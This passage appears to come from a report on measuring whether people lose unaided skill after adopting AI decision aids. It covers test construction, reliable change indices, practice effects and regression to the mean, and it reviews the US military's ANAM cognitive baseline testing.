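The first step is to break the job into sub-tasks and mark the ones the tool will take over. For example, an analyst who searches satellite photographs for military vehicles finds objects, identifies them, counts them, compares them with earlier photographs, judges what the activity means and decides what to report. If the analyst's unit will soon receive software that draws boxes around possible targets, the tool might take over the finding, identifying and counting. Managers may not know which sub-tasks are hard. Proctor and colleagues suggest asking experienced staff which parts of a job are most demanding, which suffer most under stress, and what kinds of mental error lead to mistakes.

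The unit must then decide which sub-tasks people still need to do unaided, which Reid calls drawing the competence line. It might permanently stop requiring analysts to count hundreds of parked lorries unaided, but still require them to find and identify vehicles when the network fails and to reject a box around the wrong object. The baseline should focus on finding and identifying. A few questions about what the activity in a photograph means would help show whether skill shifts from searching to analysis.

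Next, the unit needs photographs with known answers. Good sources include exercises in which the army knows where its vehicles were, and old cases that later evidence settled. Agreement among senior analysts is a weaker answer key, since they may all have missed the same camouflaged vehicle. The tool's own output is worse still, because an analyst who spotted something the tool missed would lose marks for being right.

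Questions about what an activity means may have no single correct answer. The armed forces have long faced this problem with tactical decision games, in which players read about a situation and draft orders, and experts then debate the best course of action. *Using Tactical Decision Games as a Cognitive Assessment and Development Tool* (Biggs and Anderson, 2025) considers these games as a form of cognitive assessment. The unit could save its analysts' written answers and have the same experts mark early and late answers together, without being told which are which. Otherwise, a change in the experts' standards could look like a change in the analysts' skill.

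### Rare cases and the tool's mistakes

A random sample of everyday work is a poor test of rare events. If one photograph in 200 shows a missile launcher, a random set of 120 has a 55% chance of containing none. The unit should therefore include many more launchers than analysts normally see. It should also run the tool on candidate photographs before deployment, and keep some of those it gets wrong. One version of the test might look like this:

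| Photographs | Number | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| No vehicles | 50 | False alarms |
| Common vehicles, from easy to hard | 30 | Ordinary finding and identifying |
| Missile launchers | 15 | Rare but important targets |
| Vehicles that the tool missed | 15 | Ability to find what the tool overlooks |
| Harmless objects that the tool boxed | 10 | Ability to reject a false alert |

The unit should report each row separately, because an overall percentage from this test would not match the analyst's accuracy at work. The analyst will probably also find a larger share of the launchers on the test than in daily work, since people miss more targets when targets are rare. This difference matters less when comparing results over time, as long as the later test has the same mix. Even with 15 launchers, one person's score is only a rough estimate, since each miss lowers it by almost seven percentage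 points. The unit may detect only a large loss on rare cases for a single analyst, though it could detect a smaller average loss across a team.

### Leaving room at the top of the scale

A ceiling effect occurs when a test is so easy that many people score at or near the maximum. The Montreal Cognitive Assessment, which doctors use to screen for dementia, has a maximum of 30 points, and a score below 26 counts as a sign of impairment. It suits screening, but most healthy analysts would score close to 30 whether their work was excellent or mediocre.

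A standard model of test questions shows how much a ceiling can hide. Let *s* be a person's skill and *d* the difficulty of a question, on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*s* − *d*))).

Suppose an analyst's skill falls by one unit. On easy photographs, where *s* − *d* falls from 4 to 3, the expected score out of 40 drops from 39.3 to 38.1. On harder ones, where it falls from 1 to 0, the expected score drops from 29.2 to 20. The same loss of skill produces about one extra mistake on the easy test and about nine on the harder one. A ceiling on scores also hides improvement, which would bias an evaluation against a tool that teaches people something.

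The unit can avoid this by trying the photographs on a few analysts who won't take the real test, and choosing mostly ones that some of them get wrong. If all the photographs were very hard, the unit would have the opposite problem, a floor effect, where weaker analysts score so low that they have little room to get worse. A mixture of difficulties is safer, especially for a team that includes both veterans and trainees.

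A coarse scale causes similar problems. Li and colleagues first ran an experiment with Connect Four in which the unaided score could only be 0, 1, 2 or 3. They switched to Othello partly because its scores range from 0 to 64.

### Time limits, speed and confidence

Someone who has lost fluency at a task can often hide it by taking longer, so the test needs a time limit similar to the job's, and the retest must use the same limit. At one minute per photograph, the analyst would have two hours for all 120. The software should still record the time taken on each photograph, since people can slow down or speed up within the limit.

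People can usually work faster by accepting more mistakes, a relationship called the speed-accuracy trade-off. If the unit combines speed and accuracy into a single number, it may misread a change. These are invented results for the analyst on two equally difficult versions of the test:

| | Before deployment | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs judged | 120 | 120 |
| Time taken | 108 minutes | 80 minutes |
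| Correct | 108 | 90 |
| Wrong | 12 | 30 |
| **Accuracy** | 90% | 75% |
| **Correct answers per minute** | 1.00 | 1.13 |

Correct answers per minute have risen by almost 13%, while mistakes have more than doubled. If each mistake could send a missile to the wrong place, this is a serious decline in performance. The unit should report time and accuracy separately, and divide mistakes into missed vehicles and false alarms.

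Separate figures still leave open whether the analyst has become less skilled or merely hastier. Biggs, Pettijohn and Sherwood, in *How speed impacts threat assessment in lethal force decisions*, found that people under time pressure needed less information before they decided whether something was a threat. They used a drift diffusion model, which Biggs and Heller's special-operations proposal also recommends. The model treats a quick two-way decision as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence until it reaches one of two thresholds. Let *v* be the average rate at which evidence builds up, and *a* the distance between the thresholds. If the process starts midway between them and the noise has a standard size of 1, then

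accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−*va*)),

average decision time = (*a* / 2*v*) × (1 − e^(−*va*)) / (1 + e^(−*va*)).

With *v* = 1 and *a* = 2.2, a person is right 90% of the time and takes 0.88 seconds on average. If they become hastier and *a* falls to 1.4, accuracy drops to 80% and the average time to 0.42 seconds. If they instead get worse at extracting information and *v* falls to 0.63, accuracy also drops to 80%, but the average time rises to 1.05 seconds. In the first case the person may only need to slow down, while in the second they probably need training.

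This model suits decisions that take about a second, and would not describe a minute-long search of a photograph well. As a simpler check, the unit can give some photographs a much shorter limit, say 20 seconds, in both the baseline and the retest. An analyst who has lost skill should do worse under both limits, while one who has only become hastier should do about as well as before under the short limit, because everyone has to hurry then.

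The analyst should also give their confidence in each answer as a percentage. At the baseline, perhaps 90% of the answers they give with 90% confidence are correct. If only 70% are correct a year later, the analyst has become overconfident and may fail to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they need one. The Othello experiment gives some reason to check for this. After the unaided games, people who had earlier used the chatbot rated their success at 2.95 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.51 in the control group, although they had played hardly any better.

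### Preparing versions for retesting

If the analyst sees the same photographs again a year later, the score will partly reflect memory. The unit therefore needs at least two versions, or forms, of the test, with different photographs but the same mix of targets and difficulty. Li and colleagues did this on a small scale by choosing Othello endings that called for similar strategy but had different best first moves. Building all the forms is much easier before deployment, when the unit can still try them out on analysts who have never used the tool.

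Two forms are rarely equal in difficulty. Suppose Form B is four percentage points harder than Form A. If everyone takes A first and B a year later, the team will seem to have lost four points of accuracy. If a randomly chosen half takes B first, that half will seem to have gained four points, which will offset the other half's apparent loss in the team's average. Each person's measured change will still be off by four points, so the unit should also use the trial results to estimate the difference in difficulty and adjust individual scores. Some of the change that remains after this adjustment will come from chance and from familiarity with the test.

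The unit should keep all the forms out of training courses, where analysts might learn the answers, and away from the tool's developer. If the developer trained the next version on the photographs in them, the tool would do unusually well on those photographs, and a later comparison of aided and unaided scores would exaggerate how much the tool helps.

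## Telling real change from noise in repeated scores

An analyst whose skill has not changed will rarely get the same score twice, even on two equally difficult forms of a test. Sleep, distraction, lucky guesses and the choice of photographs affect the result. Psychologists treat an observed score as a true score plus measurement error, where the true score is the average a person would get over many sittings if practice had no effect. The baseline and the retest each have their own error, so the difference between them is less certain than either score.

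Suppose an analyst taking the photograph test has an 80% chance of being right about each of the 120 photographs. The standard error of the score, meaning the typical size of its chance variation, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 120), or 3.7 percentage points. For the difference between two sittings, it is √2 times as large, or 5.2 points. An analyst whose ability hasn't changed would therefore score at least 5 points lower on the retest almost one time in five. On the 15 missile launchers alone, the standard error of the difference is nearly 15 points, or about two launchers.

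This calculation allows only for luck on individual photographs. Tiredness or a noisy room can affect a whole sitting, and measuring that effect requires testing the same people twice.

### The reliable change index

Test-retest reliability, or *r*, is the correlation between two sets of scores from the same people when they have not changed in between. If *r* is 1, the first score predicts the second perfectly, and if *r* is 0, it doesn't predict it at all. If the scores have a standard deviation of *S*, the typical error in a single score is *S*√(1 − *r*), and the standard error of the difference between two scores is *S*√(2(1 − *r*)).

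The reliable change index divides a person's change in score by that standard error. People also tend to do better on a retest because they have taken the test before, so a common version of the index first subtracts the average change among people who had no other reason to change:

RCI = [(Y₂ − Y₁) − C] / √[(S₁² + S₂²)(1 − *r*)].

Y₁ and Y₂ are the person's two scores, C is the average change in the comparison group, and S₁ and S₂ are that group's standard deviations at the first and second tests. *Evidence for Added Value of Baseline Testing in Computer-Based Cognitive Assessment* (2013), a study of 8,002 US service members, used an index of this kind. Other researchers have proposed different denominators, and Maassen notes in *Reliable change assessment in sport* that the resulting indices all have the same name. Anyone using a published cut-off should therefore check which formula produced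 it.

If a test has a standard deviation of 10 at both sittings, a reliability of 0.70 and an average practice gain of 3 points, the denominator of the reliable change index is √(200 × 0.30), about 7.7. Ninety per cent of people whose ability hasn't changed will have an index between −1.64 and +1.64, so their change in score will be within 12.7 points of the expected 3-point gain. A person is therefore classed as worse only if their second score is at least 9.7 points below their first. If the reliability were 0.90, the denominator would be about 4.5, and a drop of 4.4 points would be enough.

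| | Reliability 0.70 | Reliability 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the difference | 7.7 | 4.5 |
| Drop needed for a flag | 9.7 | 4.4 |
| Chance of flagging someone who has not changed | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of flagging a true loss of 5 points | 16% | 30% |
| Chance of flagging a true loss of 10 points | 36% | 72% |

The better test is twice as likely to detect a loss of 10 points, or one standard deviation. It still misses more than a quarter of such losses and most losses of 5 points, so when the test flags nothing, that is weak evidence that an analyst's skill is intact.

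An organisation can catch more losses by accepting more false alarms. At the 80% level, the multiplier is 1.28 instead of 1.64. On the less reliable test, a drop of 6.9 points is then flagged. The chance of catching a 10-point loss rises from 36% to 50%, but the share of unchanged people flagged as worse also rises, from 5% to 10%. That may be acceptable if a flag leads only to another test, but not if it takes someone off the job. *Assessing individual-level change in dementia research* describes a reliable change as a prerequisite for a meaningful one. A flag makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the organisation still has to judge whether the loss matters for the work.

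### Reliability in published studies

Commercial tests of attention and memory often have reliability well below 0.90 when people retake them a year later. *Test-Retest Reliability and Interpretation of Common Concussion Assessment Tools* (Broglio, Katz and colleagues, 2017) analysed repeated baselines from 4,874 American university athletes, excluding those diagnosed with a concussion during the study. Each university used one of three computerised tests: ImPACT, Cogstate or CNS Vital Signs. The first two sittings were on average 316 days apart.

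| Test and score | Reliability | Average change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| ImPACT: verbal memory | 0.50 | +0.05 |
| ImPACT: visual memory | 0.58 | +0.11 |
| ImPACT: visual motor speed | 0.72 | +0.13 |
| ImPACT: reaction time | 0.47 | +0.05 (faster) |
| Cogstate: processing speed | 0.49 | +0.09 |
| Cogstate: attention | 0.56 | −0.01 |
| Cogstate: learning | 0.54 | +0.28 |
| Cogstate: working memory speed | 0.59 | +0.15 |
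| CNS Vital Signs: overall index | 0.33 | −0.01 |

None of these reaches 0.75, which some researchers treat as the threshold for good reliability. Other studies give different figures for the same products. Cogstate and ImPACT appear similarly reliable among these athletes, but *Reliability of Computerized Neurocognitive Tests for Concussion Assessment*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies, found acceptable reliability in 75% of results for Cogstate and only 25% for ImPACT.

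Reliability estimates for ANAM, the US military's test, also vary widely. The 2013 study gives 0.4 to 0.8 for the individual subtests and 0.62 to 0.74 for the overall score, and suggests that a gap of more than a year between tests lowered the overall score's reliability. *Neurocognitive Assessment Tools for Military Personnel With Mild Traumatic Brain Injury* reports 0.72 to 0.86 for retests within 11 days and 0.7 to 0.8 for retests after one, three and five years. Both ranges exclude simple reaction time, which was less reliable. *Assessing head injury risk and neuroprotective effect of ketone monoester supplementation*, a study of military parachute training, cites about 0.91 for the overall score.

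The choice among these figures greatly affects who gets flagged. Suppose a unit used 0.91 in the worked example when the correct value for its staff and interval was 0.62. It would flag anyone whose score dropped by 4 points, instead of only those whose score dropped by more than 11, and would wrongly flag as worse about 21% of people whose performance hadn't changed.

Part of the variation comes from the time between tests. Over several years, people's abilities change by different amounts, which lowers the correlation even if the test is precise. Breit et al. (2024), in *Stability of Cognitive Abilities*, gathered 1,288 correlations from 205 studies, partly to examine how stability differs between abilities, tests and populations. For judging a change over a year with an AI decision aid, the most useful reliability estimate comes from similar people tested a year apart who didn't use one.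 The index then shows whether a change is unusual after allowing for how much people's abilities ordinarily change in a year.

Reliability also depends on how much the people tested differ from one another. In the worked example, the error in a single score has a variance of 30, out of a total of 100. A unit that hires only strong candidates might have a standard deviation of 7, and so a total variance of 49. The same test with the same error would then have a reliability of only (49 − 30) / 49, or 0.39. If the unit combined its own standard deviation with the published reliability of 0.70, it would get a standard error of 5.4 for the difference, when the correct value is still 7.7.

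The index is also based on the assumption that chance differences follow a bell curve, which is a poor assumption for an easy test on which many people score near the maximum. Broglio and colleagues avoided it by taking their cut-offs directly from the changes observed in healthy athletes. This method requires a large comparison group.

### Practice effects and how they hide a decline

Scharfen, Blum and Holling (2018), in *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests*, describe three kinds of explanation for practice effects. Taking a test may improve the ability itself, make people less anxious and more familiar with the format, or teach them strategies that work only on that test. Their meta-analysis of 36 studies found that people responded 0.24 standard deviations faster at the second test than at the first. The gain grew to 0.37 by the third test and 0.50 by the fourth,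 with no sign of levelling off, though few studies included that many tests. Complex tasks produced larger gains than simple ones, about 0.27 against 0.11 at the second test.

Test scores seem to level off sooner than response times. *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) combined data on 153,185 people and found no further gains in scores after the third test. The size of the initial gain is less settled. *Implications of short term retest effects for longitudinal change* (Salthouse and Tucker-Drob, 2008) cites research in which it averaged 0.40 standard deviations or more, well above any gain in the athletes' second year. Among the roughly 500 athletes who took ImPACT a third time, the gains since the first test had grown to between 0.14 and 0.23. C depends on the test, the interval and how often people have taken the test, so an organisation can't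 look up one number for it.

Ignoring practice effects makes a decline harder to see. An analyst who loses 3 points of ability and gains 3 from familiarity will get the same score. In the worked example, a manager who left out the practice correction would wait for a drop of 12.7 points, and would catch a true loss of 10 only 23% of the time instead of 36%. *Detecting significant change in neuropsychological test performance* compared four ways of judging change and found that the index without a practice correction did worst. Astronauts complain of "space fog" but often show no significant change on tests. In *Future research directions to identify risks and mitigation strategies*, NASA and European Space Agency experts list practice effects among the likely reasons.

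A missing practice gain can therefore be informative. *A review of the validity of computerized neurocognitive assessment tools* describes a study in which US Military Academy cadets took ANAM before any injury and again several times over two weeks. Only the uninjured cadets showed significant practice effects, and the researchers suggested that the lack of a gain might be one of the better signs of impairment after concussion. Similarly, an analyst whose score stays level while similar colleagues without the tool improve by 3 points may have lost some skill, but with a standard error of 7.7 points, that comparison is weak evidence about any one person.

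Researchers who study astronauts combine several remedies for practice effects, each of which has a weakness. *Cognitive performance in ISS astronauts on 6-month low earth orbit missions* used a test battery that has 15 alternate versions and published corrections for practice, and gave the astronauts a practice session before collecting any pre-flight data.

Alternate forms keep people from reusing answers they remember, but they don't prevent people from getting used to the format or learning strategies that work on every form. The forms can also differ in difficulty, which is why the photograph test needed a trial run on other analysts.

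Practice sessions before the baseline let the largest gain from familiarity happen before measurement starts. But they take staff time, and response times may not level off even after three sessions. Familiarity can also fade. If analysts practise intensively before the baseline and then don't see the test for a year, they may score lower on the retest because they are rusty, and managers could mistake this for deskilling. *Cognition and Neuropsychological Changes at Altitude*, a review of research conducted on mountains and in low-oxygen conditions, mentions a field study that added training sessions between test days to keep participants familiar with the tests. A short warm-up before both the baseline and the retest would be a precaution that takes less staff time.

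A control group that takes the same tests on the same dates gives a direct estimate of the practice effect. In *Social cognitive training among individuals with schizophrenia*, researchers subtracted the control group's average change before deciding which patients had responded to treatment. This corrects everyone by the same amount, even though some people learn more from a first test than others. The estimate is also uncertain when the group is small. In the worked example, which has 20 people, the standard error of the average gain is 1.7 points, so a measured gain of 3 points could easily reflect a true gain of 1 or 5.

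The control group must also not have experienced what the organisation is investigating. The study of service members estimated its correction from half of the same soldiers, all of whom had been overseas, so the correction would have cancelled out any decline they shared. An organisation that estimated the practice gain from its own AI users would make the same mistake and could miss a decline that affected all of them.

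### Regression to the mean

Suppose someone scores 115 at the baseline, on a test with a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.70. That person is probably good, but probably also had some luck. People whose true score is around 110 are much more common than people whose true score is around 120, so a score of 115 is more often a lucky result from the first group than an unlucky one from the second. Leaving practice aside, the expected retest score is

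100 + 0.70 × (115 − 100) = 110.5.

A fall of 4.5 points is therefore the most likely outcome for someone whose ability hasn't changed. A practice gain of 3 points would offset most of that fall, leaving an expected score of 113.5. With a reliability of 0.90, the expected fall before any practice gain would be 1.5 points.

Regression to the mean becomes a serious problem when an organisation uses the baseline to decide who gets the tool. Managers may well give a new AI system to their best people first. If they choose the top 10% on the baseline test, that group will have an average score of about 117.5. Its expected average on the retest is 112.3 without the practice effect and 115.3 with it. The other staff will improve by slightly more than the 3 points due to practice, because excluding the top scorers leaves a group that had slightly more bad luck than good on the baseline test. The pilot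 group will therefore appear to have fallen behind by almost 6 points even if the tool has done nothing. With 30 people in the pilot, the standard error of their average change is about 1.3 points, so this false difference would easily be statistically significant.

Choosing the weakest performers has the opposite effect and makes a useless or harmful tool look helpful. One fix is to select people on one test and use a second test as the baseline, so that most of the regression to the mean happens before the comparison begins. A better fix is to list suitable people and randomly choose which half gets the tool first, because both halves then regress equally on average.

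The reliable change index does not correct for regression to the mean. An alternative is to predict each person's retest from their first score, the reliability and the average practice gain, and then see how far the actual retest falls below the prediction. The typical error of such a prediction is *S*√(1 − *r*²), or 7.1 points here. The two methods can disagree about the same person, as in these invented cases:

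| | Analyst C | Analyst D |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 115 | 85 |
| Retest | 104 | 80 |
| Reliable change index | −1.81, flagged | −1.03, not flagged |
| Predicted retest | 113.5 | 92.5 |
| Retest minus prediction, divided by 7.1 | −1.33, not flagged | −1.75, flagged |

The index flags Analyst C, whose high first score was likely to drop anyway. It misses Analyst D, who was expected to rise towards the average but fell further below it. *Detecting significant change in neuropsychological test performance* also found that the choice of method made a large difference to some predictions, especially for people with extreme first scores. It recommended prediction by multiple regression, which can also account for factors such as age. But the prediction will be poor if it assumes the wrong average. If Analyst C belongs to an elite team whose members usually score about 115, there is no reason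 to expect a fall towards 100, and the index may be right to flag the drop.

### False alarms across many people and subtests

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a manager who tests one analyst can take a flag fairly seriously, but an organisation that tests 1,000 people can expect many false alarms. Suppose 100 of them have lost 10 points and 900 have not changed. At the 90% level and a reliability of 0.70, the index will correctly flag about 36 people and wrongly flag about 45. More than half of the people flagged will have lost no skill, and the index will miss about 64 of the 100 who did.

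Testing several abilities multiplies the false alarms. Nelson (2015), in *False-positive rates of reliable change indices for concussion test batteries*, simulated people with no real change and found that with seven or more uncorrelated scores at the 80% level, the majority would show a significant decline on at least one. The arithmetic is simple. Each score has a 90% chance of not producing a false decline, and 0.9⁷ is 0.48, so 52% of people get at least one. The same reasoning gives the results of other rules for 1,000 unchanged people:

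| Rule for flagging a person | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| One overall score, 90% level | 50 |
| At least one of seven subtests, 90% level | 302 |
| At least one of seven subtests, 80% level | 522 |
| At least two of seven subtests, 90% level | 44 |

Real subtests are usually correlated, since a bad morning can affect several of them. Nelson notes that this makes an unchanged person less likely to show at least one decline. But it also makes false declines more likely to occur together, so the "at least two" rule would do somewhat worse in practice than in the table.

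Every way of reducing false alarms makes some real losses harder to find. A unit could require a larger drop on each subtest, so that only 5% of unchanged people show a decline on any of the seven. In the worked example, the required drop would rise from 9.7 points to about 16, and the unit would have only a one in eight chance of catching a 10-point loss confined to one ability. An average over all seven subtests is more reliable, but that loss would lower it by only 1.4 points. The best protection is to decide before deployment which score matters most. For the image analysts, that might be the share of vehicles they find. The unit can still look at the other scores, as long as it treats a decline on one of them as a reason to test again.

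A second retest compared with the same baseline adds less evidence than an independent comparison would, because an unusually lucky baseline makes both retests look like declines. Among people whose performance hasn't changed but whom the index flags once, it will flag about a quarter again, compared with 5% if the two comparisons were independent.

### What several baseline sessions add

The unit can reduce this problem by testing people more than once before deployment and averaging their scores. If each score has an error variance of 30, the average of *k* baseline sessions has an error variance of 30 / *k*, and the standard error of the difference between that average and a single retest is √(30 + 30 / *k*). The last column below shows how far a person's change must fall short of the change expected from practice to be flagged at the 90% level.

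| Baseline sessions | Retest sessions | Standard error of the difference | Shortfall needed for a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.7 | 12.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 6.7 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 6.3 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 7.4 |

Adding only baseline sessions improves precision modestly, because the single retest still contains all of its own error. Even with unlimited baseline sessions, the standard error would not fall below 5.5. Three sessions before and three after measure change as precisely as one before and one after on a test with a reliability of 0.90. A unit cannot add baseline sessions after deployment, so if time is short it should run the extra ones beforehand and decide later how many retests it needs.

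Several sessions also reduce regression to the mean. Someone who averages 115 over three sittings is less likely to have been lucky than someone who scored 115 once, and their expected retest score, before allowing for practice, is 113.1 instead of 110.5. Repeated sessions show whether a person's scores have settled. If an analyst scores 92, 97 and 101, the average of 97 understates their ability when the tool arrived, and a later score of 98 could hide a loss. The unit might discard the first session as practice or hold another one.

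These benefits depend on holding the sessions on different days. If someone sleeps badly and then takes the test three times in one afternoon, all three scores will be affected, and averaging them won't remove the effect. The control group also needs to follow the same schedule, because someone taking a test for the fourth time has had more practice than someone taking it for the second. Three sittings of a 20-minute cognitive test take an hour in total, while three of the two-hour photograph test take six hours and use up three forms.

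### Judging one person and estimating a group average

Most of the noise in individual scores cancels out in a group average. The standard error of an average change is the individual standard error divided by the square root of the number of people. Suppose 100 analysts start using a tool and lose an average of 4 points of unaided ability, while 100 similar analysts continue without it. Both groups gain 3 points from practice, so the users' average falls by 1 and the control group's rises by 3. The standard error of the difference between the groups is 7.7 × √(2 / 100), or 1.1 points, so a loss of 4 is easy to distinguish from noise. Yet if each user had lost exactly 4 points, the index would flag only about 13 of them. It would also wrongly flag about 5 people in the control group.

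An organisation deciding whether to change how it uses a tool mainly needs the group average, and can get it from a test that would be too unreliable for decisions about any one person's career. For a result such as the adenoma detection rate, precision also depends on how many examinations each doctor does. A larger group does not remove errors that everyone shares. If all the users take the retest in the week after a night exercise, their average will fall however large the group is, which is another reason to test the control group in the same week.

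A group average can also hide opposite changes in individual scores, but the spread of those changes would reveal them. Measurement error alone gives individual changes a standard deviation of 7.7 points. If half the users lost 8 points and the other half gained 8, the standard deviation would rise to about 11. With 100 people in each group, that difference would be too large to put down to chance. The organisation would then know that the tool had affected people differently, even if it could not yet reliably identify who had lost skill.

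## Own baseline or population norm: the US military's cognitive testing

The largest attempt to judge people against their own baselines is the US military's cognitive testing programme, which has collected millions of scores since 2007. It is designed to detect brain injury, but the people who run it have had to decide whether to compare a new score with the same person's earlier score or with a population norm. An organisation introducing an AI decision aid faces the same choice. Norms are much cheaper because one reference sample serves everybody. Researchers and officials have disagreed for more than a decade about whether individual baselines are worth the extra cost.

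### A test for brain injury

Automated Neuropsychological Assessment Metrics (ANAM) is a set of computer tasks that takes about 20 minutes. In one task, people press a button as soon as a symbol appears. In others, they do simple arithmetic, remember a pattern of squares, or learn which symbols go with which digits and recall the pairs later. Questionnaires ask about sleepiness, mood and past head injuries. Clinicians and researchers often score each task by the number of correct responses per minute, which can hide a trade-off between speed and accuracy.

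Military researchers began developing the test in 1984 to measure how drugs and nerve agents affect performance, according to the Defense Health Board's *Review of the Scientific Evidence of Using Population Normative Values* (2016). The Board advises the Defense Department on medical matters. Huda's *How did the ANAM evolve into an operational and clinical tool* traces the test's origins to Army research on sleep loss, heat and jet lag. Demand grew when roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan left many troops with concussion, also called mild traumatic brain injury.

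In 2008 Congress told the Secretary of Defense to assess and document the cognitive functioning of troops before sending them overseas. The department chose ANAM and required everyone to take it within the 12 months before they left. If someone had a blast injury or a blow to the head and still had symptoms a day later, guidelines suggested repeating the test 24 to 72 hours after the injury. A clinician could then compare the result with the person's baseline or, if there wasn't one, with norms from 107,000 service members, grouped by age and sex. TRICARE, the military's health programme, nevertheless told troops in a leaflet that their results were not compared with anyone else's.

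### What 8,002 service members' scores showed

Comparing someone with a norm and with their own baseline can lead to opposite conclusions, as with Doctors A and B earlier. *Evidence for Added Value of Baseline Testing in Computer-Based Cognitive Assessment* examined how often this happens. The study included 8,002 service members, almost all of them soldiers, who took ANAM before and after going overseas, on average 13 months apart, and reported no recent concussion. The researchers used a random half to estimate how much scores ordinarily change, then applied both methods to the other 4,001.

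They set equally strict cut-offs for the two methods. A reliable change index flagged 3.7% of people as having declined from their baselines, and the norms flagged 3.4% as unusually low. But the two methods mostly flagged different people:

| | Low against norms | Normal against norms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Declined from baseline** | 47 | 100 | 147 |
| **No decline from baseline** | 90 | 3,764 | 3,854 |
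| **Total** | 137 | 3,864 | 4,001 |

The 90 people who scored low against the norm but hadn't declined from their own baseline provide the best evidence for baselines. Their average score was 2.15 standard deviations below the norm before they went overseas and 2.13 below it afterwards. Scores that low on two occasions a year apart are unlikely to be bad luck. A clinician with only the norms might have suspected a brain injury in people who were performing as well as they had before they left. The problem would be worse under the looser rules that the researchers believed clinicians used, which required only a very low score on one subtest or fairly low scores on two. Under those rules, 21.8% of the whole sample would have looked impaired without having declined.

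The 100 people who had declined but looked normal are harder to interpret. Their average score fell from 0.92 standard deviations above the norm to 0.51 below it. The researchers could not tell whether this was a real decline or regression to the mean. A group with such a high average baseline probably includes many people who were lucky that day. Given the reliability of ANAM's overall score, 0.62 to 0.74, the group's average should fall by about 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations even if nobody's ability had changed. The actual fall was much larger, but the researchers had selected the people with the biggest declines, so the group probably also includes many who were unlucky on the retest.

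Chance could account for all of the declines. At this cut-off, the index should wrongly flag about 5% of people who haven't changed, or about 200 of the 4,001, but it flagged only 147. The researchers had no second baseline, which would have helped to show whether the high first scores were typical, and no detailed medical records, which might have revealed unreported injuries.

The two methods would overlap little even if nobody had changed, because one flags low scores and the other flags large falls. With a test reliability of 0.70, fewer than one in five of the people flagged by one method at the 5% level would also be flagged by the other. The study therefore shows that the choice of method greatly affects which individuals are flagged, but it does not show that the baseline method flags the right ones. Two of the study's authors receive royalties from sales of ANAM.

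### Comparing the methods in injured troops

The 2013 study left out people who reported a recent concussion, so it could not show which method is better at detecting one. In 2016, researchers funded by the US Navy compared the methods in 616 service members, 528 with a concussion and 88 without. For each subtest, they subtracted either the population norm or the person's own baseline from the score recorded in the war zone.

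They then calculated the area under the curve, the chance that a randomly chosen injured person looks worse than a randomly chosen uninjured one. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect test 1. The average across the subtests was 0.65 with norms and 0.66 with baselines. The researchers concluded that baselines had no clear advantage, although a study with only 88 uninjured people could have missed a small one.

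Measurement error can explain why the baselines helped so little. Let *S* be the standard deviation of scores among uninjured people and *r* the test's reliability. When a clinician compares uninjured people with the norm, the results have a standard deviation of *S*, partly because people differ in ability. Comparing them with their own baselines removes those lasting differences but adds the error in the baseline, so the standard deviation becomes

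*S*√(2(1 − *r*)).

This is smaller than *S* only if *r* is above 0.5. The table shows what would happen if an injury lowered everyone's score by the same amount and the norm method gave an area under the curve of 0.65.

| Reliability | Standard deviation with baselines, as a multiple of *S* | Expected area under the curve with baselines |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.64 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
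| 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

Since the reliability of ANAM's subtests ranges from about 0.4 to 0.8, an average gain of 0.01 is close to what one would expect. Baselines from a more reliable test would be much more useful. Clinicians could also get more from a baseline by using it to predict the person's later score, as described earlier for Analysts C and D. The standard deviation is then *S*√(1 − *r*²), which is never larger than *S*, so a baseline used this way should not do worse than a norm.

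### The Defense Health Board's advice

In 2014 the Defense Department asked the Defense Health Board whether norms could replace baselines. The research the Board reviewed was inconsistent. In a study of college athletes by Schmidt and colleagues, comparing athletes with their own baselines detected 2.6 times as many impairments as comparing them with norms on a reaction-time task, but norms detected 7.6 times as many on the arithmetic task. Louey and colleagues found that norms missed 27.6% of the injured athletes whom baselines had identified. The Board agreed that a good baseline should, in theory, be the best comparison, but it called the evidence inconclusive and warned that many stored baselines might be poor, for reasons such as low effort and group testing.

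It also criticised the norms, which accounted only for age and sex. A preliminary analysis looked at people whose scores were more than one standard deviation from the average and who had no symptoms or reported history of brain injury. The norms misclassified 64.3% of them. The analysis presumably treated the baseline comparison as the correct answer, which would make the norms look worse than they are.

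The Board suggested adding education, rank and scores on other standardised tests to the norms. This would turn the norm into an estimate of each person's missing baseline. An organisation that has already introduced an AI decision aid could similarly estimate its staff's baselines if it has their old training results, though the estimates would be rougher than real baselines.

The military rarely used the baselines it had collected. By early 2015 it had given more than 1.8 million ANAM tests, of which 93.7% were baselines and 4.6% were follow-ups. One reason was that around 80% of brain injuries happened on home bases, where the policy didn't require the test. Another was that clinicians had to request a baseline from a call centre by phone, email or fax, and in the programme's early years some thought the scores were hard to get.

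The department spent $47.7 million on the testing between October 2008 and March 2015. Licences cost $13 million, and most of the rest went on contracts for supervisors and equipment. The Board put the average cost at about $27 a test, which works out at nearly $600 for each follow-up. These figures exclude the time of the people tested, about 575,000 hours for 1.73 million baselines of 20 minutes each.

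The Board recommended that the department ask Congress to end the requirement for routine baselines and study their usefulness in injured troops instead. A baseline can be worth having even if most people never need it, because nobody can obtain one after an injury. This weakens the argument for ending the requirement because of low use. The value of baselines depends on how often the follow-up changed a patient's treatment and whether the baseline improved that decision. The Board found no sign that anyone had compiled the records needed to determine this.

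### Testing everyone throughout their careers

The military later tested far more people. Huda reports that defence laws for 2023 to 2025 extended testing to recruits and people in high-risk jobs, and that by 2025 the military was giving about 500,000 ANAM tests a year. The main concern had become blast overpressure, the pressure wave from an explosion or a heavy weapon. An artillery crew may be exposed to thousands of these waves without any one causing an obvious injury.

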